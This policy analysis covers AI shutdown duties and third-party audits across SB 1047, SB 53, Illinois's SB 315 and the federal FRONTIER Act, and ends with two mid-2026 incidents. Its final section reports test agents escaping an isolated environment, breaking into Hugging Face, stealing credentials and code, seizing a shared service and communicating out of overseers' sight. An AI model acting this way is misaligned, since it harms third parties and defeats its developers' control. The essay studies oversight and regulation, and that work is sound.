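Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "troublingly vague", citing the definition of artificial intelligence, which used terms like "outputs" and "environments" without defining them, and the requirement that a safety protocol provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Its examples did not include the words "promptly" or "full" in the shutdown requirement.

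The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied in negligence cases. It also listed factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. But it left "promptly" undefined, which was the strongest reason to call the bill vague, though its main critics didn't raise it.

A time limit for shutdown would have provided certainty but made the bill more prescriptive, which Anthropic opposed. Anthropic argued in its July letter that AI safety was too new for fixed rules and that the state might be wrong about what works. That argument is persuasive for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because researchers disagree about the methods. It is less persuasive for shutdown, since a developer can time how long its servers take to stop. The legislature could have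 required each developer to set and publish its own limit, as Anthropic wanted developers to do with the rest of their protocols.

OpenAI's partial pause after the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in has strengthened the case for clearer wording, because SB 1047 gave no standard for a partial stop.

Andreessen Horowitz also compared a kill switch to a backdoor in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as regulators. The comparison is weak because an encryption backdoor exposes secret messages, while an attacker who seizes a shutdown control can cause an outage but doesn't gain access to the weights or customers' data. The bill also didn't give regulators access to the switch. An outage could still be very costly, and an extortionist might threaten one, so a developer should protect the control at least as carefully as its other administrative systems. For example, it could require two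 people to approve a full shutdown, although this would slow the response to a real emergency.

The firm also claimed that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer couldn't know before training whether the law would cover the model. But the thresholds were based on computing power and its cost, and developers have to plan both before they reserve thousands of processors for months. Only a developer whose training run was close to a threshold would have been in doubt, and it could have built the switch as a precaution.

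### Auditors without agreed standards

Andreessen Horowitz objected that the lack of standard metrics and benchmarks for AI safety would make audits difficult for both auditors and developers. Lofgren similarly called the available standards and evaluations significantly underdeveloped, and she was right that the science was immature. She also wrote that the bill required firms to adhere to voluntary guidance that didn't yet exist. That exaggerates at least the final text, which only required firms to consider such guidance.

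Anthropic's experience supports her. Its leaders spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. An outside auditor would have faced the same ambiguities while knowing less about what the drafters meant. Two competent auditors could have read the same sentence differently and reached opposite conclusions about compliance.

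Supporters such as the Future of Life Institute replied that auditors would have to follow standards published by the state's Government Operations Agency. This did not address the first year of audits, which would have taken place before the agency issued its rules.

One could also reply that auditors will not develop standards until someone hires them. Companies have little reason to train specialists for work that no client has to buy, and early audits would show which methods work. Anthropic made a related point in its August letter, listing third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable because they can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This reply gives good reason to start with limited audits and publish the methods, but little support for treating the first reports as proof of safety.

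The lack of standards was a much stronger objection to auditing the whole of section 22603 than to auditing the shutdown capability. No agreed test can show that a model will never help anyone attack a power grid, but an auditor can watch a developer cut off access to a model and then check whether requests still receive answers. Auditors of ordinary computer systems have long used similar skills to check whether a company can restore its data from backups. Brundage and colleagues strengthened the objection to auditing the whole section in 2026, when they judged that the two highest levels of assurance were still not feasible.

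Andreessen Horowitz also argued that audits would be a heavy burden for startups, many of which had raised more than $100 million. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, and a company can raise that much without spending it all on a single training run. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model for less than $10 million would not have needed an auditor. For a developer above the threshold, a $1 million audit would have cost less than 1% of what it had spent on computing power.

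### Paying the auditor and protecting secrets

Under SB 1047, the developer would have chosen and hired its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid a damaging report. Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI did not raise this problem in their letters, probably because it is a reason to make audits stricter. But the objection follows from the supporters' own argument, since Bengio wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", and a company that pays its auditor and can replace them still has some influence over the findings.

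The bill's penalties for dishonest or reckless auditors were only a partial remedy. An auditor could read a shutdown procedure, ask no difficult questions and report that the procedure appeared adequate. The auditor would not be lying, and without binding rules it would be hard to prove that they had recklessly ignored best practice. The agency's rules might have dealt with fees and conflicts of interest from 2027, so the objection applies most clearly to the first year.

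Other ways of paying for audits have drawbacks too. A state agency could assign auditors and collect a fee from developers, but it would need enough expertise to choose well. Anthropic's August letter mentioned regulating insurance and a system of private regulators with incentives to prevent catastrophes. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check whether a developer can shut down its models. However, insurers need to estimate how often a disaster occurs to price the risk well, and there is no useful record of past claims for AI catastrophes.

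Andreessen Horowitz warned that competitors or criminals could obtain audit reports through a public records request, since the August draft offered no protection. The final text exempted the reports from the public records law.

The bill did not say how auditors had to protect what they learned. An audit firm that worked for several developers would hold descriptions of each one's weaknesses and could become a target for spies. Developers could have reduced some of this risk through their contracts, such as by having auditors read sensitive documents only on the developer's premises. An auditor also doesn't need a copy of the model's weights to check a shutdown, because the developer's staff can operate the controls while the auditor watches. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to limit how auditors handle information, but it is a weak argument against having audits.

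### Checking paperwork instead of safety

In its August letter, Anthropic's main worry about the audits was that poor implementation could draw attention away from "the core safety aspects of the bill". Auditors would have had to measure compliance with every requirement, including broad ones like reasonable care, while a state agency shaped the audit rules. Anthropic thought this arrangement could also produce well-defined standards and good auditors.

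Andreessen Horowitz had a similar concern about the statements that officers had to sign. It predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists less informative. It cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Similarly, if an audit report gave equal space to two hundred requirements, a reader could easily overlook the finding that nobody on the night shift could stop the model.

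This objection holds against the final text. Most of section 22603 concerned documents, assessments and procedures, and an auditor can check a document more cheaply than a working system. The shutdown duty was one of the few requirements that an auditor could have checked with a practical test, but the bill did not require such a test. A developer could have received a clean report for a well-written procedure that it had never tried. Perez has since found that leading developers' safety frameworks don't provide for halting a running model, which strengthens the objection to audits that only compare a company with its own documents. SB 1047 would at least have required the protocol to cover shutdown.

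Anthropic preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe if defects in their safety protocols had contributed to it. This would give developers a reason to care more about results than paperwork, and would let them choose their own methods. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, even if it causes a $50 billion disaster. Liability also can't stop harm that has already begun, as a shutdown capability is meant to do. It is therefore better to use audits and liability together than to choose between them.

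### A state law for a national problem

OpenAI objected that risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It also warned that differing state laws would spread scarce experts more thinly and drive companies out of California. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association asked for a veto in a letter on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and companies (NVCA, 2024). Both houses had already passed the final text, so the August amendments had not satisfied all the bill's opponents.

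Wiener called the threat that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to companies elsewhere that offered their services to Californians. He also said that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, but the company had not criticised the shutdown or audit clauses.

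Bengio would have preferred a federal law and supported the state bill because Congress was gridlocked. Anthropic, which expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, also doubted that Congress would act in time. Under its final text, the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

Andreessen Horowitz also raised a constitutional objection, arguing that the bill placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce and did not require a developer to have any connection with California. The final text still did not require a connection, since it defined a developer only by what it had trained. A court might have limited the law to companies that do business in the state, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute by writing that limit into the bill.

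For shutdown, the strongest argument for federal action is that models run in many places at once. California could have required a company in San Francisco to be able to stop copies of its model running in Virginia, but it would have had less influence over a cloud operator with no business in California. The argument is weaker for audits, because an auditor can examine a developer's records and staff at its headquarters. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress almost two years after these letters, which weakens the case for having waited for federal action. The federal directive of June 2026 supports OpenAI's claim that national security disputes over models end up with the federal government.

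### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave his reasons in a short message to the Senate. The message does not mention the shutdown duty or the audits, and describes the bill's requirements only as "certain safeguards and policies". Zvi Mowshowitz, in a commentary on the veto, interpreted these as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

Newsom's first reason was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The Assembly committee had conceded part of this in June. Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost requirement, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted.

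Newsom's argument that small models may be dangerous is a good reason to change which models a law covers, but not to drop the shutdown duty or the audits for the largest models. It is also in tension with his complaint, in the same paragraph, that the bill might curtail innovation, because the remedy for dangerous small models is to regulate more of them. A wider shutdown duty would also have had limits, because small models can run on ordinary computers, where a developer is less likely to control the copies.

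His other main reason was that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Chamber of Commerce had similarly complained in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The bill's requirements would have applied to a covered model even if it was used to write advertisements, but not to a small model that helped a hospital decide which patients to treat first.

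Regulating how a model is used makes sense for many harms, such as discrimination in hiring, but less sense for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. The same weights that write advertisements for one customer can help another plan a cyberattack, and a model that acts against its developer's wishes may do so during an internal test, before it has any customers. The developer needs to be able to stop the model however it is used. The use does matter for deciding when to stop it and how quickly, since stopping a model that writes advertisements harms fewer people than stopping one that a hospital relies on.

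Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. This resembles Lofgren's objection that the science was immature, although Newsom did not apply it to auditors. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in regulating potential national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences. The veto is therefore not evidence that he opposed a shutdown duty or mandatory audits in principle, and in September 2026 he ordered the state to consider both.

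In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". The same day, Newsom announced that Li, one of the best-known critics of the kill switch, would help lead the state's work on new guardrails, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The other leaders would be Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

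After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group endorsed a "trust but verify" approach, which Wiener's next bill, SB 53, implemented through disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. But SB 53 left out SB 1047's outside audits, so the public still had to rely largely on what developers chose to reveal about whether they could shut down their models.

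## Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, which audit developers without a separate shutdown duty

SB 53 nearly included weaker versions of both safeguards. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by disclosing that it could not. The amendments would also have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow.

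Neither proposal is in the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. The subject closest to shutdown is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Under the more specific early July version, developers were to describe the steps they would take, whom they would notify and how quickly.

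The final text also defines these incidents narrowly, counting loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model escapes from a test and does $200 million of damage to other companies' servers but hurts nobody. The damage is well below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. The developer's incident plan probably wouldn't have to cover this, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

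If a developer's framework promises a shutdown, the developer must keep that promise, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Without an outside audit, the Attorney General would learn of a breach mostly from the developer's own reports or from employee whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires frontier developers to publish a framework and undergo an outside audit. It is the first US state law to require such audits. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July.

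The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives developers a year to follow their frameworks before audits begin on 1 January 2028. Illinois will have audits two years sooner than the California committee proposed.

Each year an independent third party must check whether the developer is following its own framework. The act sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results. It also exempts specified information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so most outsiders may see only the published version.

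LegiScan's summary lists the subjects a framework must address: assessing catastrophic risks, mitigating them, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of internal use. Shutdown is not on the list. Critical safety incidents appear separately, as events developers must report to the state. A developer could choose to describe its ability to stop a model as one of its mitigations, which would give an auditor a reason to check it.

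The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum fines are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. They are trivial for the largest developers, which will probably care more about the embarrassment of a bad audit.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

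Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require an annual compliance audit of every "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because this definition depends mainly on spending, the bill would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the Illinois audit requirement would miss.

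Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its own published framework. The developer would have to provide timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit, whereas SB 1047 would have given auditors access only to unredacted materials. The FRONTIER Act auditor could therefore question the engineer on night duty and would have a good argument for watching a shutdown test. The developer could limit note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

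Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, so some of the conflict of interest in SB 1047's audits would remain.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which plausibly include the controls for stopping a model. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive an unredacted copy. The audit clause entitles the Attorney General, who would bring any federal lawsuit, only to the redacted copy. The government's lawyers might therefore have to learn of a serious finding about a shutdown control from the Under Secretary.

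The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored its framework for a month could be fined up to about $30 million. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not require harm or an imminent threat for a penalty, so a developer could be fined for breaking a commitment about shutdown before anyone needed to shut a model down.

The July text does not require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. It requires the framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which it defines more broadly than SB 53 does. The definition includes any loss of control, whether or not it injures someone, so it would cover the incident in which a model did $200 million of damage to servers. But a developer could meet the requirement by describing how it would investigate the incident and inform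 its managers.

The Under Secretary could close this gap through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which would be due within 180 days of enactment and have to cover each listed subject, including incident response. These requirements could make every framework name the people who can stop a model and state how long a stop takes, and auditors would then check both. However, the bill would not require the Under Secretary to include anything about shutdown.

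The drafting is also flawed. The penalties are for violations of Section 4, which sets out what a framework must contain but doesn't mention the minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors' account of the bill, describes frameworks as having to meet those requirements. A court would probably read the bill that way, because the regulations would otherwise have little purpose, but a cross-reference would have removed the doubt.

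### A broader review for the largest developers

The July text adds a further requirement for "very large" developers, which have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to review AI developers. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate and whether the developer follows them.

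| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Reviewer's licence | None required | Issued by the Under Secretary |
| Frequency of reports | Every year | At least every six months |

An organisation of this kind could report a missing shutdown procedure as a deficiency even if the developer had never promised one. Whether it would depends partly on how the bill defines adequate. A developer passes if its mitigation ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this standard compares total benefits with total risk, it doesn't require the developer to take every cheap precaution. A reviewer could therefore pass a very useful model that lacks a reliable shutdown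 switch, even though building one would cost little compared with the benefits.

By contrast, the licensing rules give reviewers a good reason to make a note if they find that nobody has tested the shutdown switch. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

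The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the organisation would then have a week to say whether it considered the response adequate. The bill does not expressly require developers to adopt the recommendations, though regulations could specify when they must. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

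The head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough of these organisations, how independent they were of the AI industry, and what threatened that independence. This is a useful check, because a reviewer can satisfy every formal rule and still depend on two or three clients. But the report would not cover the auditors who do the yearly compliance audits, and they would be the only reviewers the bill requires for many developers below the "very large" threshold.

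### Emergency orders and state laws

The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

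An order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it in the suspended activity. That would probably include a cloud company that kept selling access to the model after receiving notice. The July text might therefore cover copies of the model that SB 1047's separate duties on developers and cloud operators might not have covered.

The threat of such penalties gives a developer a strong reason to be able to stop its models. But the bill would not require anyone to check in advance that it can. If a developer had overestimated its ability to do so, the government might find out only when an order's deadline passed and the model was still running.

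The July text would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, another frontier AI law, as the kind of statutes this clause targeted. A state could arguably still have revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, because that is not a transparency, audit or reporting obligation, but not the bill's outside audits of that requirement.

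### The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident became public around the time the bill was introduced. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also wanted to hold a September committee markup, the session at which members amend a bill. Containment means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer put it. Shutdown is a separate safeguard, which a developer may need precisely when containment has failed.

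By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still in talks with Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version. It describes the bill as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Like the July text, the revised bill relies on independent verification organisations, but it would not override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could go ahead even if Congress passed it.

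Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and it also relies on verification organisations to do the evaluations. A regulator with this power could refuse approval until the developer had demonstrated a shutdown, which would be a stronger incentive than a fine. However, requiring approval before release would not prevent harm from a model that the developer is still using internally.

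The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. They announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, which is closer to a government inspection than a third-party audit. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

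Under the draft, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That wording could support a shutdown rule, since people who can't stop a model have little meaningful oversight of it. The Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the government might be able to order a developer to stop without having evaluators in place to check whether it could.

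All three proposals would give the government some power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any of them requiring developers to maintain a shutdown capability or test it regularly.

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but under a new number and starting again in committee. The deadline matters less for the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

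Some developers may have outside auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Whether those auditors examine a developer's ability to shut down its models will depend on what the developer hires them to check.

### Two frameworks and one slow cluster

The Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit both check whether a developer has kept the promises in its framework. An auditor has to test shutdown only if the framework includes a promise about it, either because the developer chose to make one or because a minimum standard required it.

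Alder and Birch are two invented companies with identical computer systems. Each can cut off its customers within minutes but needs nine hours to stop one research cluster, because the cluster's software automatically restarts any job that fails. Neither company's managers know about the problem.

In its framework, Alder promises to stop every copy of a model on its own systems within one hour of deciding to, and to hold a drill every six months. Its auditor asks for the records of the last drill and finds that staff left out the research cluster. The auditor asks them to repeat the drill with the cluster included, and it takes nine hours. The auditor reports a material deviation from the framework, which Alder has to explain publicly.

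In its framework, Birch promises to assess critical safety incidents promptly, inform senior management and take proportionate measures. The framework does not mention stopping a model. Birch's auditor finds two minor incidents in the past year, confirms that staff assessed both and told management, and reports that Birch has complied, possibly without ever asking about the research cluster.

Alder now looks like the more dangerous company, but the two differ only in that Alder made a promise someone could check. Alder can fix the cluster or change "within one hour" to "as quickly as practicable" in its framework. Under SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, so critics might notice. But rewriting the sentence is much easier than rebuilding the cluster's software, and next year's auditor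 would probably then find Alder compliant.

Birch's omission is the more realistic case, given the gap Perez found in the leading developers' frameworks. Unless those developers add a promise about shutdown before 2028, auditors could find them fully compliant in the first Illinois audits without testing whether they can stop their models.

If a regulation set a minimum standard requiring every framework to state a maximum stopping time, Birch would have to measure its systems before choosing a number. It would then either discover the slow cluster or publish a number that its auditor could show to be wrong. A verification organisation might also find the problem, but under the July text only if Birch had passed the higher revenue and spending thresholds.

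### Is it enough to audit a developer's promises?

The best argument for this design is that it gives auditors something definite to check. Critics of SB 1047 objected that auditors had no agreed standards for AI safety. Even without such standards, an auditor can check whether a company held the drill it promised. The design also lets developers adapt their frameworks to their own systems.

Audit requirements without a separate shutdown duty have also proved easier to pass. SB 1047 was vetoed, whereas nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has since endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers, had concerns about an earlier federal draft but praised the FRONTIER Act's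 "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Once auditors have the right to question staff and examine systems, a legislature can add shutdown to the audit with a single clause.

Companies may find the design easy to accept because it lets them decide what they are judged on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made a broader version of this objection. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gave the July bill a mixed review. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that audits be mandatory and independent.

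The coalition's letter does not discuss shutdown, but the argument applies especially well there, because the time it takes to stop a model is easier to measure than most AI risks. Letting developers set their own time limit therefore has little benefit, and it rewards the company that promises least.

A clean report could also mislead people. A hospital choosing between Alder and Birch might reasonably prefer the company that passed its audit. The auditor could reduce this risk by stating that the framework contained no shutdown commitment and that the audit had not tested one. The July text would require the report to describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, but not to list important subjects the framework left out.

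The disclosure clause that California dropped in 2025 would have dealt with much of this problem. If Birch had to state in its framework whether it could stop its models, and how quickly, its auditor would have a claim to check. Birch could still choose a shutdown time of nine hours, but the hospital would know that before it signed a contract, and so would the officials who might one day order Birch to stop.

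## Two events of mid-2026 that tested shutdown and containment

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off every customer. In July, OpenAI discovered that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and it had to stop them. Because both events were real and unplanned, they are better evidence of whether a shutdown works than a written promise, although they tested different abilities.

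### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In a letter on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, or providing either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of officials' fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the finding too minor to justify a recall.

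The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic, which announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. Anthropic evidently acted within hours, but its announcement did not say when the last customer lost access, so it is unclear how long the withdrawal took.

Everyone lost access to the models, even firms with only American staff, because Anthropic couldn't cut off foreign nationals alone. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as outside it, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that there was no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

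Anthropic complied even though it disagreed with the order, whose legal basis was open to question. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a model answers a question from someone abroad. A developer that went to court before complying might have left the models running for days, however good its technical controls were.

### What kept running, and how service returned

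Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could switch to those, but for some customers they weren't good enough. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies around the world whose cyber capabilities "were stunted by the loss". But S&P Global (2026) reported that the letter came shortly after Anthropic had released the two models, so few customers would have had time to rebuild their work around them. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be a harder test.

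It is less clear what happened inside Anthropic. The order barred foreign employees, but not American employees, from using the models, and the announcement was about customers. American researchers and automated tests could therefore lawfully have kept using both models throughout. It is also unclear how quickly AWS acted on Anthropic's request to revoke its customers' access.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after the order.

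Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own platforms, with access through the large clouds to follow "as quickly as possible", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had also added a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because the safeguards and terms of access had changed. A customer whose software relied on the model's earlier behaviour would have had to retest it.

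### Cutting off customers is not a full shutdown

The withdrawal is strong evidence that a developer, with help from cloud companies, can end customers' access to a hosted model worldwide. Anthropic withdrew two products it had just launched, at the end of a working week and under an order it opposed.

But the withdrawal was not a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it, which would have included any copies that Anthropic's own researchers were using. The Commerce Department did not ask for one. The withdrawal also did not test whether a model could interfere with its own shutdown, or whether customers' agents stopped carrying out tasks the model had already given them.

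An auditor visiting in May could have predicted much of this by asking for a list of every route by which customers reached the models, finding out who would answer the phone at each cloud company on a Friday night, and watching staff cut off a test account on each route. The auditor could easily have missed the lack of a nationality check, because an auditor concerned only with stopping a model completely has no reason to ask whether the developer can stop it for only some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

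### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. It put the agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test.

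Hugging Face later recovered traces of about 17,600 actions over almost four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, but they also took credentials and copied some of the company's private code.

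Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

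On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's network. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July, writing that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert. Even a perfect shutdown switch would not have stopped that intrusion, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it while it was happening.

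### Earlier warnings, and a restart

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

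That decision looks worse in hindsight. A test that asks agents to attack software will set off security alarms even when it goes as planned, so responders need a way to tell expected alarms from dangerous ones. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that reached Hugging Face came from later runs.

OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in early July is harder to defend. On 4 July, agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the incident had not understood that agents were communicating with each other, although colleagues had seen this in May and again in June.

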